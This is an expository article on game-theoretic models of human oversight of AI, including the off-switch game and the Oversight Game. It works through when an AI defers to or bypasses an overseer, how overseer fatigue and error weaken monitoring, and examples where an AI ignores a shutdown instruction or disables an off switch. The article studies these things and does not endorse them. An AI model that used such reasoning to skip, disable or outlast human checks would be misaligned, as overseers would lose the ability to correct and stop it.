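# Modelling human overseers as known, stationary players in AI oversight games

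## What an oversight game assumes about the human

An oversight game is a small mathematical model of an AI system that works under human supervision. The players are an AI and a human overseer. The AI has an action ready, such as running a command or lifting a crate, and can either carry it out alone or submit it to the overseer, who then approves it, replaces it or stops it. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Researchers build such models to find out when an AI that competently pursues its payoffs would submit to a human without being forced to.

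*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single encounter in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this to many steps. At each step, a pretrained agent proposes an action, and the AI chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask" while the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human's judgement affects the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged.

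In the off-switch game, both players receive whatever the action is worth to the human, which the robot can only estimate, and the robot can ask the human without penalty. In the version of the Oversight Game that Overman and Bayati test, both players lose a large amount whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, and a small amount for each question and each act of overseeing. So the AI in these models has no hostile aim. Failures come from what the players know, the penalty for asking, or how the human responds.

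### The overseer as a response function

The model represents the human as a response function, a rule that gives the probability of each reaction the overseer might have to each situation or proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a function that maps the action's value to the probability that the human lets the action run. Her reasons and mood affect the model only through that probability. The AI's choice depends on it because the value of submitting an action to her is an average over her possible responses. The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of submitting the action minus that of the AI's best alternative, and the AI submits the action if Δ is positive.

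In a constructed example, a coding agent proposes changes to a company's software. Each proposal has a 0.8 probability of being good, worth +10, and a 0.2 probability of being harmful, worth −30. The agent cannot tell good proposals from harmful ones. The overseer approves good proposals at rate g and harmful ones at rate b, the false approval rate. A rejected proposal is worth 0, and each request for approval subtracts 1 because it interrupts the overseer.

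Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per proposal on average. If the agent asks, only approved proposals run, so asking is worth 8g − 6b − 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so acting alone is the better alternative to asking. The gain from asking is therefore Δ = (8g − 6b − 1) − 2 = 8g − 6b − 3.

If the overseer approves every good proposal (g = 1), asking is worthwhile only while b is below 5/6. This threshold is lenient because the harm is large. Harmful proposals lower an unsupervised agent's payoff by an average of 6 per proposal, and a request lowers it by 1, so catching one harmful proposal in six is enough to offset the request. Mistaken rejections tighten the threshold quickly. At g = 0.9, b must be below 0.7.

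| False approval rate b (with g = 1) | Value of asking | Δ | Agent's best choice | Harmful actions run per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | +5 | ask | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +2 | ask | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | +0.2 | ask | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.4 | act alone | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | act alone | 20 |

The agent benefits from asking because g and b differ. If an overseer approves good and harmful actions at the same rate p, asking is worth 2p − 1, which never reaches 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise point out that if the human's choice is unrelated to the action's value, their robot never does better by waiting for that choice than by taking the best of its other options.

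False approval rates above 5/6 belong in the analysis, because a rate that high has been measured. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. In each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%, so b was about 0.86. With the constructed payoffs and g = 1, asking would be worth about 1.8, and the agent would do better alone. The payoffs are invented, so this result proves nothing about any real product. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and Anthropic published the figure in support of replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

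### Rational, stationary, known

A modeller who writes g and b as plain numbers and lets the agent calculate with them is assuming a lot about the human.

A rational overseer always picks the option that is best by her own values, given what she knows. In the off-switch game she knows exactly what the action is worth to her, so she lets it run when that value is zero or more and stops it otherwise. In the coding example, the same knowledge would give g = 1 and b = 0. At the opposite extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a toddler alone in a self-driving car, whose use of an off switch would depend little on how well the car was driving.

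An overseer who acts rationally given what she knows can still approve harmful actions and block good ones. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a user who wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is compatible with. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is good in two of them and harmful in the other two. If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, which lets through one good combination and one harmful one. She therefore has g = b = 1/2, the same rates as a coin toss. She does better than the coin only because the harm she lets through has a payoff of −1, while the harm she blocks would have had a payoff of −5.

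A stationary overseer's response function does not change with time, workload or past interaction. Overman and Bayati define a stationary policy as one that assigns probabilities to a player's moves in each state, so time and history affect those probabilities only if the state includes them. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of AI assistants that must work out a person's goal, Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a human policy might depend on history but set that possibility aside "for simplicity". They cite an earlier result that some optimal human policy does not depend on history, but that result concerns what an ideal human could do and does not show that actual people respond this way.

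There is some evidence that human overseers change over time. In Anthropic's study, testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, and those who met it after 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people and don't track any one person's decline. Taken at face value, the difference raises b from 0.83, almost exactly the constructed threshold, to 0.95. People also change because they learn. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a person who is still learning which options give high rewards, and help that ignored her learning left her worse off than no help in almost every case.

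An overseer is known if the AI, or the designer who proves the guarantee, can write down the overseer's response function correctly, so this condition is more about the modeller than the human. If the coding agent believes that b is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, it acts alone and loses 3.8 per proposal, even though its overseer is doing good work. Modellers usually meet the condition by making the structure of the game common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Garber and colleagues list this among their standard assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also makes the prior, the starting probabilities for what the human wants, common knowledge in its worked example, but states in its conclusion that this is unlikely to hold in real applications.

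An overseer can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- A senior engineer makes the best call her information allows, but she learns more about the software every week and keeps her priorities to herself. She is rational, and neither stationary nor known.
- A reviewer has for years approved every change shorter than twenty lines and refused the rest, whatever the change does, and nobody has noticed. He is stationary, and neither rational nor known.
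- A night-shift reviewer's false approval rate climbs from 0.2 at midnight to 0.6 at dawn, along a curve her employer has measured. She is known, and neither rational nor stationary.

The night-shift reviewer also shows that stationarity depends partly on what the modeller counts as part of the situation. If the situation includes the hour, one unchanging rule describes her whole night. The modeller can include anything observable in the same way, but the reviewer's attention is much harder to observe than the hour.

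Whether the human is rational is also partly a modelling choice. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic because it modelled the human as an irrational player. They replaced her with a rational player whose utility function is random. The same presses of the switch can then count as errors or as rational choices under changing preferences, and the robot's calculation requires only the resulting probabilities.

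### The overseer who reacts to the agent

Unlike the time of day, many of the things that shape an overseer's response depend on the agent, such as how many requests she has already read that day, how the agent words them, and how the last ten turned out. An endogenous overseer is one whose response function depends on what the AI has done. Most oversight games exclude her without comment, because they define the overseer's response as a function of the current proposal alone, which leaves out the agent's record.

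*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates the point with two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a human's approval. One guard escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. Turan argues that calling the second guard safer, as most people would, treats the reviewer as a "fixed, reliable oracle". By the three-hundredth routine approval she is tired and used to clicking yes, so she approves a malicious action that comes late in the queue, while a reviewer with five requests reads each one properly. Turan's numerical results come from an assumed fatigue curve rather than observed reviewers, though Anthropic's session figures are consistent with them.

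A reviewer who tires as time passes is not stationary, but the agent has no influence over her tiredness and can only adapt to it. If she tires with each request instead, g and b depend partly on the agent's own earlier decisions. The value 8g − 6b − 1 then covers only the present request and omits its effect on later ones. That effect could be harmful, if requests wear her out, or helpful, if they teach her what to look for. In both cases, an agent that cares about long-run payoffs has a reason to consider her future responses when it decides whether to ask.

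### What "stable" means, and why it is not "safe"

Reassuring results about oversight games are often claims that the two players end up in stable behaviour, but "stable" has several meanings. It can mean that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. This leaves open how they get there. It can also mean that if both players keep adjusting towards higher payoffs, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium and stays close to it. Or it can mean that play returns to its old pattern after a small disturbance, such as a few careless approvals or a week with a stand-in reviewer. Play at a Nash equilibrium may not recover in this way.

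None of these definitions mentions harm, and the Oversight Game has an equilibrium that holds however dangerous the AI's proposals are. In it, the AI always plays and the human always trusts. If the AI always plays, overseeing doesn't change what happens but lowers the human's payoff, so the human does best to trust. If the human always trusts, asking likewise only lowers the AI's payoff, so the AI does best to play. Because each player would do strictly worse by changing strategy alone, the equilibrium survives a small chance of mistakes.

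The oversight rate at which asking becomes worthwhile depends on the penalties. In Overman and Bayati's test on a grid of squares with lava, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 for a question. Counting only the immediate step, asking before certain danger is worthwhile once the human oversees more than one time in 500. Their simulated players began by intervening about half the time, far above that rate, and learned to avoid all violations. They also prove that such games have a safe equilibrium whenever a safe pair of strategies exists, though the unsafe equilibrium exists alongside it.

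Rational players can also get stuck in a bad outcome because neither gains by changing strategy alone. In a software example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a coding agent proposes to rewrite a login system. It has read the code and knows that the change will expose a hidden fault. The chief executive who oversees it cannot read code. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%, and values a sound change at 430 and a faulty one at −840. She therefore expects the change to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it. The agent foresees that asking her would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so it does not ask, and the faulty change goes live.

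The agent and the human could get out of this situation by agreeing that the agent will ask only when it has found a fault. A request would then warn her, and she would stop the change. Tong values this arrangement at 96 on average. Repeating the game can also help, since visible failures would in time raise her estimate of the danger.

Stable deference can be unsafe too. In the constructed example, when the overseer has g = 1 and b = 0.8, the coding agent asks her about every proposal and has no reason to stop as long as her rates hold. But sixteen harmful actions still run in every hundred proposals, compared with twenty with no overseer.

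## How a rational overseer gives the AI a reason to defer

In the off-switch game, an AI that is unsure what its overseer wants never expects to lose by deferring to her, as long as she is rational and deferring does not itself lower the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in 2016, and much later work on oversight games starts from their proof. The proof is short and shows where the assumptions about the overseer matter.

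### The moves and the payoffs

The AI moves first and can act, wait for the overseer's decision, or switch itself off. If it acts, it bypasses her, for example by disabling the off switch.

Both players receive U, the action's value to the overseer, if the action runs, and 0 if it doesn't. The AI has only a probability distribution over U's possible values, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot correctly write down everything they want.

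| AI's move | Payoff if she would stop the action | Payoff if she would let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

The overseer's choice, given by her response function π(U), matters only if the AI waits. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) notes that the AI is the sole decision-maker in this analysis, even though the model is called a game.

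### Deriving the deference incentive

Write E[·] for an average over the AI's beliefs about U. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], because an action of value U runs with probability π(U). The deference incentive is therefore

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity can be written as

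Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}.

The left-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of acting. It depends only on the actions the overseer stops. Stopping a harmful action adds to it, and stopping a good one subtracts from it. The right-hand term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, which is the average value of the actions she lets through.

A rational overseer has π(U) = 1 when U is zero or more and π(U) = 0 when U is negative. She stops only harmful actions, so the left-hand term becomes the probability of harm times the average size of the harm. She approves no harmful actions, so the right-hand term becomes the probability of a benefit times the average size of the benefit. Neither term can be negative, so Δ can't be either. If the AI thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

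In the coding example, with a rational overseer and no penalty for asking, Δ = min{0.2 × 30, 0.8 × 10} = min{6, 8} = 6. This matches the direct calculation, in which waiting is worth 8 and acting alone is worth 2. The earlier figure for a perfect overseer was +5 because it included a penalty of 1 for asking.

Deferring can also help an AI that would otherwise do nothing. Suppose 30% of the proposals are harmful. Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so without an overseer the AI would switch itself off. If it defers, it earns 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the overseer allows the good proposals and blocks the harmful ones. Deferring is therefore worth 9 more than acting alone and 7 more than switching off, so Δ = min{9, 7} = 7.

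The AI still has an incentive to defer when it is confident that its plan is good, but the incentive becomes small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the incentive to ask falls from 8 to 0.5.

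### Her decision as free information

The theorem can also be shown without averaging over U. Deferring to a rational overseer gives the AI a payoff of U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. For every possible value of U, this is at least as good as either acting or switching off. The AI benefits from the overseer's knowledge of whether the action is good before anything irreversible happens.

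Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. The theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average if the decision-maker uses it properly. Neth argues that the analogy is weaker than it seems, because an AI that defers has to carry out the overseer's decision, while one that only learns from her can still choose for itself.

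Deferring to an overseer is worthwhile only if her answers are right as well as informative. Suppose the coding agent's overseer misreads the approval screen and gets every decision backwards. If the agent defers, only harmful proposals run, and it loses 6 per proposal on average. If it knew about her mistake and could choose after hearing her answer, it would do the opposite of what she said and earn 8, the same as with a rational overseer, because her answers are equally informative in both cases.

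Neth also objects that Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Under some other decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, an agent can have reason to refuse free information. This objection is weaker against the off-switch theorem than against the analogy. If the overseer is rational and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good for every value of U, so even a very cautious AI loses nothing by waiting. The objection matters more if her answer might be misleading, or if the AI has to interpret the answer and then choose for itself.

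### If her choice were a lottery

If the overseer were replaced by a lottery that let the action run with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting can never be worth more than the better of the two. It can be worth the same, for instance when p is 1 and E[U] is positive.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a lottery to being struck by lightning, since the AI learns nothing from it about whether the action was good. They also compare the cases where waiting ties with another move to earlier work that tried to adjust an AI's payoffs so that it would accept shutdown. At best, that approach made the AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

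The lottery also helps to show where the value of a real overseer comes from. For any response function,

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U).

The product on the right is the value of a lottery with her overall approval rate. The last term, the covariance, measures how strongly her approvals go with high values of U. The rational overseer in the coding example approves 80% of proposals. A lottery with that rate would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the remaining 6.4 of her value of 8 comes from approving the right proposals. Since the lottery part never exceeds the AI's best alternative, Δ can be positive only if the covariance is positive.

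### If the AI is already certain

Suppose instead that the AI is certain of U. Its incentive to defer is then −U(1 − π(U)) if U is zero or more, and Uπ(U) if U is negative. Neither can be positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that deferring is optimal for such an AI only if the human is rational, and even then it ties with the AI's best alternative.

Small errors by the overseer are enough to break the tie. If the coding agent is certain that a proposal is worth +10 and the overseer approves good proposals 99% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10. An uncertain agent has far more reason to defer to the same overseer. If it has the original 80/20 beliefs and she also lets through 1% of harmful proposals, its Δ is still 5.86.

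A penalty for asking also breaks the tie. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* includes a proof that if communication carries any penalty, an AI with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never defers, even to a rational human. The paper also describes simulations in which robots learned a human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to defer. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

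The AI's reason to defer depends on its confidence, which may not match its accuracy. An AI that is certain and wrong does the same calculation as one that is certain and right, so it has just as little reason to defer. This is a serious weakness, because an overseer is most useful when the AI is confidently wrong.

Uncertainty about what people want can give an AI a reason to defer, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

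### What the AI must know about her choice

The AI calculates Δ using the response function it believes the overseer has. If it believes that she is rational, it defers whether or not she is. Freedman and Gleave (2022) make this point in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI learns what a human wants by interacting with her. The off-switch game belongs to this framework. They add that if the overseer approves a plan with subtle harms, an AI that wrongly believes she is rational concludes that the plan was good and may act on that conclusion later.

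When Rob has only a small incentive to defer, slight doubt about Alice's answers can remove it. In the hotel example, when Rob is 90% sure, Neth calculates that about a 1.2% chance of Alice's answer being the wrong way round is enough to make him book without asking.

In the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, the AI needs only five numbers to calculate the value of asking her: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of harmful ones, and the probabilities that she decides correctly when the action is good and when it is harmful. For the coding agent, asking is worth 8g − 6b, the same formula as before without the penalty.

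They present this result as covering any response function that depends on U, but it also requires that her errors on good actions be unrelated to how good the action is, and her errors on harmful actions be unrelated to how harmful it is. Suppose every action is good, half are worth 1 and half are worth 9, and she approves only those worth 9. The five numbers give 2.5 for the value of asking, but the true value is 4.5. So in general the AI needs to know her whole response function.

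The theorem also assumes that the overseer knows U. Garber and colleagues show that this assumption can be relaxed. Even if she is ignorant of many things, there is always an optimal way to play in which the AI defers every time, provided that the AI has no relevant information that she lacks.

Without that condition, the overseer's rationality is not enough to make the AI defer. In the file-deletion example, a perfectly rational user and the AI average a payoff of at most 1 if the AI always asks before running code. They average 7/4 if the AI asks only about code for the new version and runs code for the old version, which it has half the time, without asking. Old code at worst fails harmlessly, while new code can crash an old computer. Because the AI asks only about new code, the user also knows from a request that the code is new, and can approve it on the new system and refuse it on the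 old one.

### One round, free feedback, one source of information

The theorem covers a single decision. The overseer has no later round in which to tire, learn or change her mind, so the proof doesn't depend on her being stationary. The AI also has nothing to gain in later rounds by staying switched on.

In an example from Freedman and Gleave, a game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1, but it doesn't know these values. It proposes the harmful action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI correctly infers that this action is not worth taking. But the other action might be good and 99 rounds remain, so the AI does better by ignoring the instruction and proposing the other action. This happens even though the human is rational, because her only way to reject one action is to end the whole game.

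They fix it by giving her a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the AI down. If she still chooses shutdown, the AI can infer that nothing else it could do would be worth more to her than shutting it down, so it has no reason to stay on.

The general result also requires that asking for feedback carry no penalty. With a penalty of c per request, the AI asks a rational overseer only if Δ, calculated above, is greater than c. A penalty of 1 barely affects the coding agent, whose Δ is 6, but it would stop Rob from asking when Δ is 0.5. In Tong's login example, where the penalty is 100 and the fault is worth −840, asking about a fault is worthwhile only if the agent sees at least a 12% chance that the chief executive's priorities make the fault that bad, even if a request is sure to warn her. Freedman and Gleave think some silence is desirable, because a household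 robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limitation, which is that the AI in their model can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other ways to learn about U, it might disable the off switch, use them, and then decide for itself. Suppose the coding agent gets access to a test suite that it believes separates good proposals from harmful ones perfectly. It then expects to earn 8 per proposal on its own, the same as with a rational overseer, so its incentive to ask falls from 6 to 0. This does no damage if the tests are as good as the agent believes, but if they miss a kind of harm that the overseer would have caught, the agent no longer has a reason to ask her about those cases.

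The result also concerns one AI at a time. Agrawal and colleagues study pairs of AIs that would each defer if the other were switched off. If the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, the two AIs still defer when they operate together. For several other ways of combining the values, the researchers find equilibria in which at least one AI prefers not to defer.

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for AI policies "that are robust to a class of policies for" the human. The AI would need to know only that the human's response function belongs to some set. In the coding example with free feedback, Δ = 8g − 6b − 2. If the AI knows only that g is at least 0.95 and b is at most 0.5, Δ is at least 7.6 − 3 − 2 = 2.6, so it should ask any overseer within these bounds. If b could be as high as 0.95, Δ could be as low as −0.1, so the AI could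 no longer be sure that it should ask.

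## How repeated play relies on a fixed overseer

An overseer who interacts with an AI at every step of a long task has time to change, unlike one who makes a single decision. The Oversight Game (Overman and Bayati, ICML 2026) models this repeated interaction. Its theorems hold for some kinds of change in the overseer but not others.

### The rules

The game starts with a pretrained agent whose policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, does not change. The system carries out the agent's proposed actions unless the AI asks the human while the human is overseeing. In that case, an "oversight operator" keeps the proposed action, replaces it, or permanently shuts the system down.

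Overman and Bayati have the human and the AI move simultaneously because people cannot monitor every decision in real time, so in practice they decide beforehand whether to pay attention. The human therefore cannot override an AI that plays, even if she was watching and would have stopped the action. The off-switch game is the special case with one step, a human who always oversees, and an operator that either permits the action or shuts the system down. Both players see the state and know the payoffs, but Tong drops this assumption in the version with private information.

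Each player's value, V_AI or V_H, is the expected total of that player's payoffs over the whole run, with a payoff t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Both values depend on the AI's policy π_AI and the human's policy π_H, which gives the human's probability of overseeing in each state. This policy and the oversight operator make up her response function. Neither changes with time or past questions, so she is stationary by definition.

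### One function for both players' gains

The main theorem applies to Markov potential games, a class that Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define by a single function Φ of both policies. If the AI changes its policy and the human keeps hers, V_AI changes by exactly as much as Φ does. If the human changes and the AI doesn't, V_H changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each value then splits into a shared part and a private part that the player's own policy cannot affect:

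V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

This condition is hard to meet. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, in which one player receives 2 per step in the first state and the other receives 2 per step in the second. The players' moves don't affect the payoff in the current state, so there is no conflict within either state. But their moves jointly determine the next state, and they want different ones, so no function Φ fits the game as a whole. An AI and an overseer who disagree about where a task should go next could be in the same position.

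The simplest way to meet the condition is to give both players identical payoffs. Φ is then their common value and the private terms are zero.

### The local alignment theorem

Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one state s and changes nothing else. By the theorem, if the switch does not lower the AI's value, it does not lower the human's value either.

The theorem requires a potential game and also what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, that the human's private term U_H does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Apart from the part of the payoff the players share, being asked may burden her or make no difference, but it can't benefit her.

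The proof compares the AI's value before and after the switch. Its private term depends only on π_H, which is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

V_AI(play) − V_AI(ask) = Φ(play) − Φ(ask)

If the AI doesn't lose by the switch, then Φ doesn't fall. The human's value changes by

V_H(play) − V_H(ask) = [Φ(play) − Φ(ask)] + [U_H(play) − U_H(ask)].

Φ does not fall because the AI's own value did not fall, and U_H does not fall by the ask-burden assumption, so V_H cannot fall. The deference incentive Δ here is V_AI(ask) − V_AI(play). Where Δ is zero or negative, the human loses nothing if the AI stops asking.

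The ask-burden assumption fails for a reviewer who is paid per request or learns the software by answering requests. If each request is privately worth 3 to her and the AI gains 1 by playing instead of asking, her value changes by 1 − 3 = −2.

Overman and Bayati also offer a design in which the players' payoffs differ. Oversight always shuts the system down, only the human bears the penalty c for a question, and she values going ahead at least as highly as the AI does. They calculate that when the AI switches to playing, her private term rises by q(W_H − W_AI) + c, where q is her probability of overseeing and W_H and W_AI are the two players' values for going ahead. But in a potential game her private term cannot depend on her own policy, which includes q. In a state that the players visit only once, the formula meets this requirement only if W_H = W_AI, so the players can differ over who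 bears the penalty for a question but must value going ahead equally.

### The same overseer on both sides

The cancellation in the proof works because the theorem compares two AI policies against one overseer policy. If she also changes, from π to π′, the full change in her value is

V_H(play, π′) − V_H(ask, π) = [V_H(play, π) − V_H(ask, π)] + [V_H(play, π′) − V_H(play, π)].

The theorem covers the first bracket, the effect of the AI's switch while the overseer's policy stays at π. The second bracket is the effect of her own change once the AI has switched. If her change raises her value, this bracket is positive and the conclusion still holds. But it can be negative if she drifts because she is tired or bored, and the theorem doesn't limit how negative.

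For example, suppose both players have the gridworld's payoffs, which subtract 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 for each question and each act of overseeing. A constructed task has two states. The proposed action is safe in the first and certainly unsafe in the second, and the AI asks in both. The human trusts in the first state and oversees 99.8% of the time in the second. The AI then stops asking in the first state, and both players gain 0.1, as the theorem predicts. Later, the human starts overseeing only 95% of the time in the second state. The expected penalty for unsafe steps there rises from 0.1 to 2.5, while she saves about 0.005 on overseeing. Both players end up about 2.3 worse off than at the start, even though the AI only stopped asking in the state where its action was safe.

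The overseer's attention can also recover too late to help. Suppose her attention in the second state falls to 0.1%. A question there then prevents an expected loss of only 0.05 and carries a penalty of 0.1, so both players are better off if the AI plays, and the theorem allows the switch. If her attention later returns to 99.8%, the recovery has no effect, because she cannot override an AI that plays. Until the AI starts asking again, each visit to the state is worth about −50.1 to both players, compared with about −0.3 if the AI asked.

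Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a sequence of switches from asking to playing. If each switch leaves the AI no worse off, the human's value never falls. The human's policy, π_H, is the same at every step, so the extension covers an AI that grows more independent over months only if the overseer's policy doesn't change during that time.

### The safe equilibrium with the least oversight

A further theorem identifies a safe equilibrium in games with shared penalties like the gridworld's. A pair of policies is safe if, from a given starting state, the probability that an unsafe action ever runs is zero. Overman and Bayati take the safe pair with the lowest expected total penalty for asking and overseeing. They prove that neither player can do better by unilaterally changing its policy, provided the pair stays safe. Safe pairs never incur the penalty for unsafe actions, so their value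 is just the negative of the expected asking and overseeing penalties, which the chosen pair minimizes.

The zero-probability requirement means that if the task has to pass through a state where the proposed action is unsafe, the AI must ask and the human must oversee there every time. An overseer who attends 99.8% of the time doesn't belong to any safe pair, so the theorem does not apply to her and gives no bound on the harm her lapses can cause.

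Overman and Bayati also look for a penalty large enough to make the best of all pairs safe. They assume that every unsafe pair takes an unsafe action with probability at least η, for some positive η. The penalty must then exceed the sum of the asking and overseeing penalties divided by (1 − γ)η. With penalties of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, that is 20/η, so the gridworld's penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 0.4. But players who can randomise can make the probability of an unsafe action as small as they like, so no positive η covers every unsafe pair. Even an overseer who lapses once in a million risky states makes a pair unsafe, so the assumption has to exclude occasional lapses.

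Making the agent safe can also make it worse at its original task, and Overman and Bayati prove a bound on this loss that depends on the overseer's skill. If each correction leaves the task at most a fixed amount worse off than the base agent's own choice would have, the total loss is at most that amount divided by 1 − γ, or a hundred times the amount when γ = 0.99. The loss could be much larger if the overseer is clumsy or can correct the agent only by shutting down a task that was going well.

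### An overseer who learns by climbing

So far the human's strategy has been fixed, but the convergence theorem of Leonardos and colleagues allows for her to learn. In policy gradient, a common training method, a player repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff. When two players do this independently, each treats the other as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this treatment is exact if the other player is stationary but fails if that player is also learning.

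Potential games avoid this problem. The direction that most improves a player's own value also most improves Φ with respect to that player's policy, so two players who each pursue their own value are jointly climbing Φ. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than ε by changing alone, at some point within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the players must estimate the directions from sampled runs, the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶.

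This overseer can change, but only in small steps that raise her own value given what the AI is currently doing. The theorem doesn't cover a reviewer who grows careless at the end of a shift, or one who approves faster because of a new company rule, since neither is changing in that direction. Overman and Bayati write in a lay summary that a human whom the AI asks too often "will stop giving useful responses", but their model doesn't include this effect. In it, the hundredth question carries the same penalty as the first and gets an equally good answer.

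Climbing Φ also doesn't guarantee that the players reach its highest point. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, stress that even players with identical payoffs can have many Nash equilibria of different value, so two players can be far from the best outcome even when neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The theorem also does not cover the players that Overman and Bayati trained. Leonardos and colleagues analyse players who adjust their probabilities directly, whereas the gridworld players adjust scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) proves that softmax players also eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues bound how long this takes, but unless the training objective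 includes an extra term, the bounds contain a constant that depends on the run and can be arbitrarily large. This happens because a softmax player learns very slowly about a move it almost never makes, even if that move is better.

### Experiments without people

Overman and Bayati trained a base agent to reach a goal along dirt corridors in the 10-by-12 gridworld. They then placed lava across the corridors in three places. The base agent, which had never seen lava, walks through all three. The simulated human can recognise danger but does not know a good detour, so when she intervenes, a random safe move replaces the one the agent proposed.

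The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds, and both players' intervention rates settled at 28.2%. In a variant, a penalty of 0.05 per question applied only to the AI, and a penalty of 0.5 per act of overseeing applied only to the human. In that variant, the AI asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, again with no violations at the end.

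The measurements come from test runs in which each player always makes its most probable move. A simulated human who has learned to oversee a dangerous state with probability 0.6 therefore always oversees it in these runs. This is a reasonable way to check what the players have learned, but it removes the lapses that a real overseer would have.

The larger experiment uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email, file systems and payment services. An AI model converted each scenario into a small map of about ten states, typically with two risky ones. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to unlock the front door for everyone invited to a party that evening. The assistant could admit the wrong people, because it is unclear which emails count as invitations. It could also grant access indefinitely, because the user gave no end time.

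Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned to play, one as the AI and the other as the human. They trained on 114 scenarios, and Overman and Bayati kept 30 for testing. The average results over ten training runs were:

| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

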